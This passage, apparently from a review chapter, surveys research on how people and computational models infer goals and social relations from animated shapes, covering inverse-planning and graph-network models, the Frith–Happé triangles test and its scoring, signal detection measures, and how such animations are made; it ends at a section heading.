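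For example, suppose the observer thinks the shape between A and B is equally likely to be drifting at random or to have a goal (A or B, with β = 1). A drifting shape takes two steps towards B with a probability of 0.25. A shape with a goal does so with a probability of about 0.40, the average of 0.78 and 0.014, because the observer doesn't know in advance which goal it has. The probability that the shape has a goal is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or about 0.61. So after two steps, she should be almost certain that the shape's goal is B if it has one, but far from certain that it has one. After five steps towards B, the probability that it has a goal rises to 0.89. If it instead takes one step towards B and one back, the probability falls to 0.30.

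### Films with known goals

A maze allows only simple physical interactions, but Heider and Simmel's film has a door and breakable walls, so viewers have to work out what the shapes can do as well as what they want. To study this, *PHASE* (2021) introduced a set of animations in which a planning program chooses the shapes' actions and a physics engine, the kind of software that simulates collisions in video games, computes the results. It also introduced SIMPLE, an inverse planning model that includes the physics. In its first test, SIMPLE did better than neural networks that inferred the answer directly from the movements, without simulating any plans.

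*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller comparison with people. Its dataset contains 500 clips, each with two trapezoidal agents, walls, circular objects and a coloured landmark in each corner. The agents differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. In one clip, both want to bring a pink circle to the yellow landmark, but the green agent is too big to get past a barrier. The red agent brings the circle out to the green agent, and they carry it the rest of the way together.

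There are 36 possible goals. Thirty-two are to get one of the two agents or two objects to or away from one of the four landmarks. The other four are to get to or away from the red or the green agent. Unlike the 1944 film, every clip has a correct answer, because the experimenters gave the program the goals that caused the movement.

Ying and colleagues sort the pairs of goals into four types. Two agents can collaborate on one goal, pursue independent goals, compete to take the same object to different places, or be in opposition, where one tries to stop the other. Collaboration counts as a friendly relation, independent goals as neutral, and competition and opposition as adversarial.

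Two hundred people each judged ten of the 100 test clips, so every clip had 20 judges. They picked one of the 36 goals for each agent and a relation for each pair. On average, each person identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations correctly, compared with roughly 3% and 33% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues took the most common answer for each clip, and it was correct for 97% of the goals and 99% of the relations. Viewers don't all make the same mistakes, so most of the clips seem to contain enough information to identify the goals.

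The separate experiment also tested whether computer-planned behaviour looks like something humans would do. Three people used a keyboard to steer agents through the same environment, trying to achieve assigned goals. Other people watched either clips of these agents or matching clips from PHASE and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely humans were to act like that. The average rating was 4.06 for the human-controlled clips and 3.98 for the simulated ones.

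### How SIMPLE works

A hypothesis in SIMPLE consists of each agent's goal, attitude to the other agent and physical strength. The attitude works like ρ in the maze model, with a value of +1 for helping, −1 for hindering and 0 for indifference. There are too many combinations to test them all, so SIMPLE starts with 15 promising ones. It chooses them with a rough visual rule that favours goals the agent reached or moved closer to.

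SIMPLE then simulates each hypothesis. Starting from the clip's first frame, a planner chooses actions for both agents, given their supposed goals and what each can see. The physics engine computes what happens when they push, collide or pull on the same object. This produces the complete paths the agents would have taken if the hypothesis were true.

Next it compares the simulated paths with the real ones by adding up the distances between where the figures were and where the simulation put them. It gives a hypothesis a lower likelihood when the total is larger. This likelihood takes the place of P(path | goal) in the earlier example.

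Finally, SIMPLE revises its hypotheses. For each one, it tends to pick a short stretch of the clip where the simulation went badly wrong, and applies the visual rule to that stretch to propose a replacement. For example, if a hypothesis has an agent heading for the red landmark but the agent turns back halfway, the turn is more useful for correcting the hypothesis than the total error is. SIMPLE simulates the replacement and usually keeps it if it fits the whole clip better. Occasionally it accepts a worse one, which prevents the search from getting stuck. After six rounds, it calculates the probability of each goal by adding up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses that include it.

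### SIMPLE and its rivals

SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models tested. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's for relations of any type, or for goals in three of the four types (all except competing goals).

Ying and colleagues also tested whether SIMPLE was uncertain about the same clips as people. If 12 of 20 judges chose one goal and eight chose another, a good model of human judgement should give those goals probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the distribution of people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. When the experimenters split the judges at random into two halves, the halves' answers correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations, so SIMPLE came fairly close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach. The correlation for goals is probably somewhat inflated for every model, because it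 includes all 36 options for each agent, most of which are obviously wrong. However, the rival models were scored on the same options, and all their correlations were below 0.6.

One rival model used inverse planning without the physics. It reduced each clip to a list of facts, such as "the red agent is touching the blue circle", and inferred which goals would explain the list. It did well at recognising neutral relations between agents with independent goals, but identified only 35% of the goals in those clips. Recognising that two agents have independent goals takes little physical reasoning, but identifying those goals may require knowing, for instance, whether an agent is strong enough to push a circle to a landmark.

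Ying and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model from Google, for comparison. They gave it each clip with a written description of the agents, objects, landmarks and walls. They listed all 36 goals and asked for probabilities for ten of them for each agent, as well as for the three relations. They suggest that it did poorly partly because it lacks physical common sense, a weakness other researchers have also found in such models.

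The test can't establish that, because Gemini's task was harder. It had to find and follow the figures in the video, while SIMPLE received their exact positions. SIMPLE also contained a planner and a physics engine like those used to generate the clips, so one of its hypotheses was always close to the true explanation. Gemini could have failed to detect what happened, failed to infer why, or both. The result also covers only one model with one prompt, and newer models may do better.

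SIMPLE's advantage matters less for the comparison with people. The participants had not been told how the program planned its actions, yet their answers, including their doubts, resembled those of SIMPLE, which had this information. This resemblance is the study's best evidence that people do something like inverse planning.

### The case for visual features

Malik and Isik (2023) argue in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* that people can recognise social interactions without simulating anybody's plans. In their view, the visual system can do this directly if it represents how the figures in a scene relate to one another. They suggest that earlier visual models performed badly because those models treated a scene as a list of separate features.

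They tested this with SocialGNN, a graph neural network. The network receives each frame as a graph in which every agent and object is a point with a position, velocity, angle and size. A line joins two points when the figures they represent are touching. The network learns to combine the information from each pair of joined points and carries the result from frame to frame. At the end, it classifies the relation as friendly, neutral or adversarial, without ever representing a goal, a belief or a plan.

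Malik and Isik collected relation judgements of the PHASE clips from 308 people and trained SocialGNN on the most common answers. On new clips from the main set of 400, it came close to the level at which people agreed with one another, and it did better than both SIMPLE and a similar network without the graph. Giving that network a list of which figures were touching did not help it, so the graph structure itself seems to matter. Removing the links between agents and objects made SocialGNN worse even when the links between agents remained, so knowing what each agent is doing with the ball helps in telling whether two agents are friends.

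SIMPLE did better on the other 100 clips, which have new layouts and goals. This is consistent with SocialGNN having partly learned what friendly and adversarial behaviour looks like in familiar rooms. But SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much computing power, and it could not run on real videos of people looking at each other. SocialGNN could, though it did far less well than humans.

SocialGNN had a clear advantage because it was trained on people's answers, and the experimenters then scored both models against such answers. Those answers often differed from the dataset's labels at the time, which depended on whether an agent had the explicit goal of helping or hindering the other. Most viewers agreed with the neutral label on only 96 of the 296 clips that had it. They mostly called 80 of the others friendly and 120 adversarial. Two agents who each want the same ball at the same landmark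 look like friends, even if the program gave neither the goal of helping the other. Ying and colleagues' later labels, which depend on whether the agents' goals agree or conflict, classify only 108 of the 500 clips as neutral, close to the 112 that Malik and Isik's viewers had called neutral. Some of the high human accuracy on relations in the 2026 study may therefore come from a definition that better fits how people use the words.

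### The tug-of-war clips

The two accounts differ most clearly when agents compete for an object. In a typical clip, both agents hold the same ball and pull it towards different landmarks. Ying and colleagues added the landmarks to SocialGNN's graph, retrained it to predict goals as well as relations, and tested it on these clips alongside SIMPLE.

SocialGNN got every relation wrong. It often classified competition as collaboration, apparently because two agents competing for a ball move around attached to it, much as they would if they were carrying it together. In both cases each agent is linked to the ball, so the network would have to detect the difference in how they pull. A score of zero is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the network had learned a shortcut such as "holding the same ball means friendly". SIMPLE got 91% of the relations right. In its simulations, two agents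 that both wanted the ball at the same landmark would move there fairly smoothly, which doesn't fit the jerky, conflicting movements in the clip.

SIMPLE had trouble with the goals, however. It identified 59% of them, compared with 76% for people, though the small number of clips gives its score a wide margin of error, from 41% to 77%. It often misclassified competing agents as opposing or independent. Since competition and opposition both count as adversarial, it could get the relation right for partly the wrong reason. In one clip, the green agent steals a blue circle from the red agent to take it to a different landmark. SIMPLE correctly identified red's goal but inferred that green's main goal was to keep the circle away from red's landmark. An agent with either goal can move in much the same way while fighting over the circle.

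Ying and colleagues explain that once two agents are in contact, their movements may reveal little about where either is trying to go. Their movements before contact are often more informative, but SIMPLE compares positions frame by frame and can give those earlier movements too little weight. People may remember where the red agent was taking the circle before the green agent arrived.

These results are stronger evidence against SocialGNN as Ying and colleagues trained it than against the idea that vision recognises interactions. The network had to learn 36 goals from a few hundred clips. The paper gives the number of clips as 320 in one place and as 500, the size of the whole dataset, in another. A network trained on more examples of agents fighting over a ball might learn to recognise the jerky pulling. SIMPLE needed no examples of tug-of-war to predict that two agents with different goals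 will pull in different directions, although it did use some training data for a small network that estimates the agents' strength.

### Too slow for seeing

SIMPLE's biggest weakness as an account of human perception is that it is slow. With 15 hypotheses and six rounds of revision, it simulates roughly 90 clips to interpret one. In each simulation, the planner tries 1,000 short possible futures whenever it chooses an agent's action. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably not how people understand social scenes so quickly and effortlessly. They suggest that the brain may run only rough physical simulations and often use simple rules that need no simulation.

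Some evidence suggests that people use both methods. Malik and Isik found that SocialGNN and SIMPLE each accounted for part of the pattern in people's judgements that the other missed. On the 100 clips with new layouts, these contributions were about equal. Yun and Lu (2025), in *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, found a similar division with different materials. They had 70 students watch sets of three short animations of two triangles and pick the odd one out, which showed which animations people considered alike. These judgements correlated at 0.34 with simple visual features such as speed and distance, and at 0.41 with the verbs other people had used to describe the animations. The features and the verbs explained partly different aspects of the judgements. Both correlations are well below 0.81, the highest the data allowed, so much of what makes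 two animations seem alike remains unexplained.

Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, looked for signs of the two methods in brain activity. They scanned 25 people watching 50 of the PHASE clips, each cut to ten seconds. They expected SocialGNN to match activity in the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the sight of people interacting, and SIMPLE to match activity in the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about others' beliefs. They tested this by checking whether clips that a model treated as similar also produced similar patterns of brain activity.

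Their prediction was wrong. Both models matched activity in both regions on the right side of the brain, and each explained some of the activity there that the other did not. The experimenters had chosen clips on which the models differed from each other but agreed with people, which made separate contributions easier to find. It is unclear how large these contributions would be with ordinary clips.

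SocialGNN and SIMPLE differed more in when they matched brain activity than in where. SocialGNN's match rose early in the clips and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew steadily towards the end. The difference was significant in the superior temporal sulcus and fell just short of significance in the temporoparietal junction. This fits the idea that people quickly form a visual impression of an interaction and then work out the goals behind it. But the analysis was exploratory, and brain scans of this kind are too slow to show whether each region does both jobs or the two regions pass results back and forth.

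A combined model could use a fast network to suggest what is happening and keep simulation for the difficult cases. SIMPLE already does this to a small extent by using a visual rule to choose its first hypotheses. Ying and colleagues propose going further by training a network to reproduce the answers SIMPLE reaches through simulation. Such a network could answer almost instantly, and on familiar kinds of clips its answers might be indistinguishable from those of an observer who worked through the agents' plans. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need clips with unfamiliar layouts, or clips in which a fight over a ball looks like teamwork.

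## The triangle animations and how answers are scored

PHASE clips have correct answers because a program gave the agents their goals. The correct answers for the Frith–Happé animations, one of the most widely used tests of theory of mind, come from short scripts. Frances Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith introduced the test in 2000. Its silent clips show a large red triangle and a small blue one moving around a white screen. *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019) lists the test among the twelve measures of social understanding that reviews of psychiatric and neurological research mention most often.

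### Three kinds of clip

The standard set has 12 clips, each 34 to 45 seconds long, with four in each of three conditions. In the random clips, the triangles drift about or bounce off the walls without responding to each other. In the goal-directed clips, they chase, fight, follow or dance with each other. In the theory-of-mind clips, one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or feels by coaxing, mocking, surprising or seducing it. Each clip's intended label is the category and story its makers gave it, and scorers use this label as the correct answer.

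In the coaxing clip, the red triangle tries to persuade the reluctant blue one to go outside. Researchers don't always use the same words for these stories. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, a study of Chilean students, lists "cheating" where most other studies list "coaxing".

The random and goal-directed clips serve as controls. A viewer who says little about all the clips may be shy, bored or unable to find the words. Those explanations are less likely if she describes the fight and the chase as well as other viewers do but misses the coaxing.

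After each clip, the experimenter asks a neutral question. Zunhammer, Halski and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients*, asked "What just happened in the cartoon?" and offered only general encouragement. Because the experimenter doesn't mention thoughts or feelings, viewers who describe them do so spontaneously. Eddy considers this spontaneity one of the test's strengths.

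Other versions of the test reveal more about the expected answer. Chahboun, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to the Social Mind*, asked people what they believed the triangles were doing, which assumes that the triangles were doing something. Some experimenters also show a practice clip from each condition and explain its plot to anyone who misreads it. A viewer who has just heard that one triangle was persuading the other knows what kind of answer the experimenter expects.

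### Turning a description into a score

The usual scoring guide comes from Castelli (2000), in *Movement and Mind*, a brain-imaging study of six adults. It has four scales, and most researchers use two of them. The intentionality score rates how far a description credits the triangles with purposes and mental states. It runs from 0 to 5, and Chahboun and colleagues give example verbs for each level:

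| Score | What the viewer describes | Example verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement without a purpose | floating |
| 1 | A purposeful action that doesn't involve the other triangle | walking, swimming |
| 2 | A purposeful action with the other triangle | fighting, following |
| 3 | A response to what the other triangle does | chasing, holding |
| 4 | A response to what the other triangle thinks or feels | discussing, encouraging |
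| 5 | An attempt to change what the other triangle thinks or feels | convincing, cheating |

Levels 1 to 3 roughly correspond to goal attribution, and levels 4 and 5 to mental-state attribution. The scale has no separate level for perceived animacy, so a viewer who sees the triangles as alive but says only that they are floating scores 0.

Some score levels differ only slightly. "Fighting" gets 2 because both triangles act at the same time, and "chasing" gets 3 because one acts in response to the other. "Following" gets 2, so a viewer can lose a point by choosing a milder verb for the same movement. Chahboun and colleagues scored the verbs to make the rating less subjective, but this makes the score depend heavily on vocabulary. Their participants spoke Spanish, so the English examples are translations, and a verb in one language may fit two levels in another.

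Researchers usually add up the scores for the four clips in a condition, for a total from 0 to 20. A higher total is not always better. Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues (2022) explain in *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* that a good description scores low on random clips, in the middle on goal-directed clips and high on theory-of-mind clips. The 1,492 Danish adolescents in their study who had no autism diagnosis followed this pattern, with average totals of 2.0, 9.7 and 14.3.

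The appropriateness score rates how well the description matches the intended story. Andersen and colleagues used a 0-to-3 version, which gives 0 for silence or "I don't know", 1 for a wrong interpretation, 2 for a partly correct one and 3 for a correct one. The total for four clips ranges from 0 to 12. The same adolescents averaged 10.1 on the random clips, 9.2 on the goal-directed clips and 6.8 on the theory-of-mind clips. They used plenty of mental-state language for the theory-of-mind clips, but often told a story that differed from the script.

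Three invented descriptions of the coaxing clip show how an answer can score high on one scale and low on the other. The scores use the 0–5 version of the intentionality scale and the 0–3 version of the appropriateness scale.

| Description | Intentionality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| "Red is trying to talk Blue into going outside, but Blue doesn't want to." | 5 | 3 |
| "The big triangle pushes the little one out." | 2 | 2 |
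| "Blue knows that Red has been lying, and pretends to believe it so that Red will feel guilty." | 5 | 1 |

The viewer who wrote about lying and guilt gets full marks for intentionality, although the script includes neither. Her answer is more elaborate than the correct one because it has one triangle thinking about the other's thoughts. The viewer who saw a push described something that is in the script but left out the persuasion. A scorer might give that answer a 3 for intentionality instead of a 2 if she interprets the push as a response to Blue staying put.

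### The same name for different scales

Many studies use other versions of these scales under the same names. Chahboun and colleagues score appropriateness from 0 to 2. To get 2, an answer must mention both the blue triangle's reluctance and the red one's persuasion, so the answer about pushing would get 1. They reserve 0 for silence and answers that mention nothing on the screen, so it isn't clear how they would mark a detailed but mistaken story. *Effectiveness of the serious game ‘You & I’ in changing mentalizing abilities*, a trial with adults who have mild intellectual disabilities, scores intentionality from 0 to 3, so its top mark is the same number that Castelli's scale gives to a description of a chase.

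Other researchers give each description a single score. Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, had two markers score each typed answer out of three against the original mark scheme. *Humorous peer play and social understanding in childhood* (2025) gives children 1 for describing an action, 2 for an interaction and 3 for explicit mental-state terms such as "think", "want" or "feel". Its final measure is the number of theory-of-mind clips for which a child used such terms. Taken literally, the 1-to-3 scale gives "Red wants to go out" a higher score than "Red tricks Blue", which Castelli's guide would give a 5.

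Adding the scales together can hide the difference between a rich answer and a correct one. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* (2025) combines three scores for each of four theory-of-mind clips: intentionality from 0 to 5, appropriateness from 0 to 2, and one point for describing a mental state. The maximum is 32, but only 8 of those points depend on getting the story right. A viewer who invented an elaborate but wrong story about lies and guilt for every clip could get 24 points without any credit for appropriateness. A viewer who gave four answers like the one about pushing would get about 12.

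Longer answers also tend to score higher. Zunhammer and colleagues found that word count correlated at 0.40 with intentionality scores and 0.34 with appropriateness scores. Someone who understands more may have more to say, but a talkative person also has more chances to use a verb that earns a high score. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same experiment shows that a conclusion can depend on which scale is used. Thirty patients with chronic pain averaged 14.9 out of 20 for intentionality on the theory-of-mind clips, and 30 healthy people averaged 16.4, a barely significant difference. For appropriateness, the patients averaged 7.9 out of 12 and the healthy people 8.1, which was not a significant difference. Zunhammer and colleagues concluded that the patients' mentalising was subtly impaired. The patients may instead have understood the clips about as well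 as the healthy people but been less inclined to put thoughts and feelings into words.

### Klin's scores for the 1944 film

Ami Klin's Social Attribution Task, also from 2000, uses Heider and Simmel's film, which has one long plot instead of 12 separate scenes. The task derives seven indices from what a viewer says about the film. Two of them, both called theory-of-mind indices, measure the use of mental-state terms, one for thoughts, beliefs and desires and the other for emotions. Another, the animation index, measures how sophisticated the viewer's social interpretation is overall.

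Two further indices compare the narrative with the plot. The salience index measures how many of the main events the viewer mentions, and the pertinence index measures how much of the narrative relates to those events. Klin also asked viewers direct questions. The person index is based on the personalities they attributed to the shapes, and the problem-solving index is based on their answers about what happened.

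With separate indices, a viewer who talks at length about jealousy but leaves out the fight and the escape would score well on emotion terms and badly on salience, a difference that a single total would obscure. To score salience, Klin had to treat one version of the film's plot as correct. The task also has no condition in which the shapes move at random, so it can't show whether a viewer who finds jealousy in the film would find it in any two shapes drifting past each other.

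### Choosing an answer

Scoring descriptions is slow because somebody has to record, transcribe and judge them. In 2011 Sarah White and colleagues replaced the description with multiple-choice questions. After each clip, the viewer decides whether it showed no interaction, a physical interaction or a mental interaction. White's team defined a mental interaction as one triangle manipulating the other's thoughts or emotions. Twelve clips give a score from 0 to 12, and a viewer who guesses gets 4 on average.

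After each theory-of-mind clip, the viewer also chooses which of five feelings each triangle has at the end. This gives a second score from 0 to 8, with an average of 1.6 for guessing. The feelings questions can reveal when a viewer has picked the right category but misunderstood the clip. The viewer who saw lies and guilt in the coaxing clip, for example, would get the point for choosing "mental interaction" but might then pick the wrong feelings. Because the questions follow only the theory-of-mind clips, an attentive viewer can also learn from them whether her last choice was right and how many such clips remain.

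In *Further developing the Frith–Happé animations*, Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2021) put the multiple-choice test online. They wanted a test that was quicker, more objective and usable outside the laboratory, and noted that few researchers had adopted White's version in the ten years since it appeared. They developed the online test with 285 people from the general population, compared online and laboratory results in a study of 339, and then gave it to 231 autistic and non-autistic adults. *Linearly integrating speed and accuracy to measure individual differences* describes how such a test runs. Participants do three practice trials and then watch the 12 clips in random order on their own computers. After each clip they click "random", "goal-directed" or "mental", and get no feedback.

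The multiple-choice format removes the scorer's judgement and most of the advantage that talkative viewers have, but it also changes the task. A viewer who wouldn't have thought of persuasion may recognise it when she sees "mental interaction" among the options. She can also reach that answer by elimination if the triangles are clearly responding to each other but not fighting or chasing.

### How far descriptions and choices agree

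Andersen and colleagues gave both versions to 1,546 Danish adolescents, who first described each clip and then chose its category. To compare the versions, they matched intentionality scores of 0 or 1 with "no interaction", 2 or 3 with "physical interaction" and 4 or 5 with "mental interaction". The match is only approximate, because White's definition of a mental interaction describes level 5 and leaves out merely responding to a mental state, which scores a 4.

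The description and the choice agreed for 83% to 96% of adolescents on the random clips, 39% to 88% on the goal-directed clips and 35% to 61% on the theory-of-mind clips. Andersen and colleagues call the overall agreement acceptable. But nearly everyone gave the intended answer to the random clips in both formats, so agreement on those clips would be high even if the two formats measured different things.

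That was no longer true for one theory-of-mind clip, which 97% of the adolescents classified as a mental interaction but only 33% described in terms that earned a 4 or 5. People's choices agreed with their descriptions 35% of the time, compared with the roughly 34% expected if the two were unrelated. Knowing how someone described the clip was therefore almost useless for predicting which category they chose.

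Two thirds of the adolescents classified one goal-directed clip as a mental interaction, although 87% of the descriptions of it scored only 2 or 3. Andersen and colleagues suspect that the clip looks more intentional than a goal-directed clip should.

Across the theory-of-mind clips, the correlations between people's verbal and multiple-choice scores were only 0.10 to 0.20. Livingston and colleagues had found correlations of 0.26 to 0.48 in their 285 adults, which are higher but still low for two ways of scoring the same test. A correlation of 0.48 means one score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.20 means 4%.

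Part of the problem is that the categories were too easy for the adolescents. Those without an autism diagnosis classified an average of 3.6 of the four theory-of-mind clips correctly, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The description scores had plenty of room to vary, since only about half of the descriptions of theory-of-mind clips earned a 4 or 5. Many adolescents wrote about what the triangles did without mentioning thoughts, even though they had the written definitions in front of them throughout and knew that mental interaction was a possible answer.

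### Readiness to see minds and skill in telling when they are there

A viewer can get a high score because she is good at recognising when one triangle is trying to influence another, or because she sees intentions everywhere. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint light, can separate the two. It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of intention, which varies from clip to clip but is stronger on average for social clips than for random ones. She reports intention whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called her criterion.

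The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate is the share of social clips in which she reports intention, and the false-alarm rate is the share of random clips in which she does so. The function z turns each proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

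c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

d′ measures how well she tells the two kinds of clip apart, and is 0 if she can't do it at all. The criterion c is 0 if she is equally prone to both kinds of mistake. It is negative if she reports intention readily and positive if she needs a lot of convincing.

An even-handed viewer might report intention in 80% of social clips and 20% of random ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 ≈ 1.68, and her criterion is 0. A generous viewer might report it in 95% of social clips and 50% of random ones. Since z(0.95) ≈ 1.64, her d′ is about 1.64 and her criterion about −0.82. The two are almost equally good at telling the clips apart, but the generous viewer is much more willing to report intention.

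Simpler scores would rank the two viewers differently. On the social clips alone, the generous viewer seems better, with 95% correct compared with the other viewer's 80%. Over equal numbers of social and random clips, she seems worse, with 72.5% correct compared with 80%. In both comparisons, a difference in how readily the viewers call a clip social looks like a difference in ability.

Any score that uses only the theory-of-mind clips can't separate viewers who recognize mental interaction from viewers who see it in every clip. The intentionality score for those clips rises with every mental-state verb, even if the viewer would use the same verb for two triangles bouncing off a wall. A count of clips described with words like "think" and "want" has the same problem, as do Klin's theory-of-mind indices and the 32-point composite. The number of theory-of-mind clips classified correctly has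 it too, because a viewer can get all four right by choosing "mental interaction" every time.

The full multiple-choice score is better, because that strategy would earn only 4 points out of 12, but it still mixes readiness with skill, as the percentage correct does. Comparing a viewer's intentionality scores for theory-of-mind and random clips is also more informative than using either alone. A viewer who scores 18 out of 20 for the theory-of-mind clips and 2 for the random ones is telling them apart, but if she scores 14 for the random ones, she is mostly attributing intentions out of habit.

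The appropriateness score comes closest to measuring accuracy, since a rich but mistaken story scores badly. But it also depends partly on the viewer's readiness to mention mental states. The model answers used to score the theory-of-mind clips all contain mental states, so a viewer who understood the coaxing but prefers to describe only what she saw will lose marks. The d′ measure can't replace appropriateness, because it depends only on whether a viewer reported an intention, not on which one. The tale of lies and guilt therefore counts as a hit on the coaxing clip.

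The same calculation helps explain Andersen and colleagues' results. On average, the adolescents chose "mental interaction" for about 90% of the theory-of-mind clips and 28% of the goal-directed ones. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about −0.3. Their descriptions earned a 4 or 5 for 48% of the theory-of-mind clips and about 5% of the goal-directed ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.8. The adolescents separated the two kinds of clip about equally well in both formats, but were much readier to choose a mental interaction than to describe one. These figures are rough because they pool people and clips that differ considerably, but they suggest that a low intentionality score can reflect both what a person noticed and how much they need to see before mentioning a mental state.

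The standard test is too short to measure one person's d′ well. With four clips in a condition, a viewer's hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. A common correction adds half a hit and half a miss to each condition before calculating the rates. A viewer who reports intention in all four theory-of-mind clips and none of the random ones then gets a d′ of 2.56. If she misses one theory-of-mind clip, it falls to 1.81, so a single moment of inattention lowers her score by more than a quarter.

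Seeing intention in a random clip (a false alarm) is a mistake only if the clip really shows none. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports that viewers and researchers sometimes disagree about whether random clips show intention.

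## How the animations are made and who decides what they show

Researchers and viewers can disagree about whether a clip shows intention because "shows" can refer to what the maker wanted to convey, what caused the movement, or what people see. How the clip was made determines which of these a researcher can check.

### Four ways to make a clip

| Method | What the maker controls | Where the intended label comes from |
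|---|---|---|
| Animating by hand | Every position in every frame | The animator's script, if there is one |
| Recording people as they move shapes | The word or story that each person acts out | That word or story |
| Simulating agents | Goals, abilities, speeds and surroundings | The goals in the program |
| Having a language model write the code | The request, and any code or settings the author edits | The wording of the request |

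Animating by hand gives the maker the most freedom but often leaves no record of what she meant. Gordon and Roemmele (2014), in *An Authoring Tool for Movies in the Style of Heider and Simmel*, quote Heider's recollection that he and Simmel spent about six hours making their film one exposure at a time. We can't tell from his writings what story he wanted to tell, or whether he had one. Gordon and Roemmele point out that the students of 1944 knew Disney's films, so they would naturally have taken "what happened in the picture" as a question about the animators' story.

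Gordon and Roemmele built a web application, the Heider-Simmel Interactive Theater, that records what each animation's author meant it to show. An author drags two triangles and a circle around a box with a movable door for up to 90 seconds, then writes down the story she wanted to tell. Other users write their own interpretations before they see hers. The application stores each animation as a list of positions and angles over time, so researchers can later calculate exactly how everything moved.

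In a trial at a Los Angeles school, 23 students made 43 films and wrote stories for 34 of them. In one story, two brothers pester their sister until she goes to her room. In another, an "evil box" eats the circle and the small triangle, and the big triangle saves them. A viewer who took the box for a house, as Heider and Simmel did with the box in their own film, would misunderstand that story. The trial provides little evidence of how often viewers recover the intended story, because the students were supposed to interpret other people's films but spent much of that time looking for their classmates' films.

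The application also affects how the shapes move. A shape swings around behind the finger that drags it, so the part the author grabbed tends to lead. This can align the shape with its path even if the author didn't intend it, and such alignment was one of the cues that made shapes look alive in Tremoulet and Feldman's experiment. The application doesn't simulate collisions or inertia, so authors can't recreate the scene in which the large triangle breaks the walls.

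In a simulation, the maker sets the goals and a program works out the movements, as with the PHASE clips. The maker can specify the rules of movement in detail, as in the two-circle chase experiments described in *Shared and individual tuning curves for social vision* (Varrier, Su and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper. The pursuer chooses a new heading every 350 milliseconds. Its top speed is 1.5 pixels per frame and the fleeing circle's is 1.8, so it never catches its target. The target flees only when the pursuer comes within 100 pixels.

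Such programs are better suited to showing chasing or carrying than mocking or seducing, which would require a model of what the other agent feels. *An Automatized Heider-Simmel Story Generation Tool*, by Butz, Geirhos and Kneissler, describes a compromise between simulation and animation by hand, in which the user builds a story by choosing behaviours for each object.

### Asking a language model for a chase

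In *fog*, Liu and Chilton (July 2026) introduced a system in which a language model writes the code for such films. The code has two layers. A verb such as "chase" sets a shape's main path, and an adverb or emotion changes how the shape moves along it. A user can keep the chase but replace "aggressively" with "hesitantly", draw a path for a shape to follow, or change its speed with a slider.

Liu and Chilton tested whether this structure improved the animations. They had Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, animate words and phrases either as a single program without restrictions or within increasingly strict versions of their framework. Online workers rated how well each animation matched its word or phrase, from 1 to 5. Verbs averaged 4.05 without restrictions and 3.20 in the strictest version. For combinations such as "hesitantly chase", ratings fell from 3.86 to 2.84. Adverbs alone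 scored highest with moderate structure, and ratings for emotions did not differ significantly. Making the parts easier to control separately generally made the movement less expressive, so Liu and Chilton loosened the restrictions in their final editor. Of the 12 people who tried it, eight said it gave them more control than an editor with only a text prompt.

The raters knew which word they were judging, so a rating of 4 for "guard" shows that the movement suits the word, but not that viewers would have thought of guarding unprompted. The layers also make it easy to build in a shortcut. In *fog*, fear can add a tremor to the shape's other movements. If every frightened triangle in a test trembles and no other triangle does, a viewer can answer "afraid" without noticing what the triangle is running from.

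### What the path gives away

A shape's path can be informative even without an added tremor. In *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) analysed 202 clips that ordinary people had made by dragging two triangles on a touchscreen. Each clip represented one of five words: mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting.

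People tend to slow down in tight bends and speed up where a path straightens. A triangle that someone moves around an ellipse therefore speeds up and slows down twice for every 360° it turns, and five times if the path is a rounded pentagon. Schuster and colleagues measured how much of each rhythm a clip contained using a Fourier transform, which breaks a complicated wave into simple waves of different frequencies.

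The animations for the five words differed significantly in nine frequency bands. "Following" had the most movement in the lowest band, between about 0.2 and 1.5 cycles per full turn, which corresponds to loose, doodle-like paths. "Surprising" stood out at around five cycles, which corresponds to a pentagon-like path. "Surprising" and "fighting" both had a lot of movement between about eight and ten cycles. Schuster and colleagues can only speculate about why "surprising" is linked to a pentagon-like path.

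These are differences between averages, and the experiment didn't test how often the path would identify the word for a single clip. But they suggest that a program could do better than chance by measuring curves, without representing either triangle's goal. The Frith–Happé animations have the same problem. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that the paths in the random, goal-directed and theory-of-mind clips are easy to tell apart. The triangles also spend less time moving and stay closer together in clips whose stories involve more mental states. When the triangles bounce off the walls like billiard balls, a viewer can get the intended answer from the rule "straight lines mean random" without checking whether the triangles respond to each other.

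### Control clips and other safeguards

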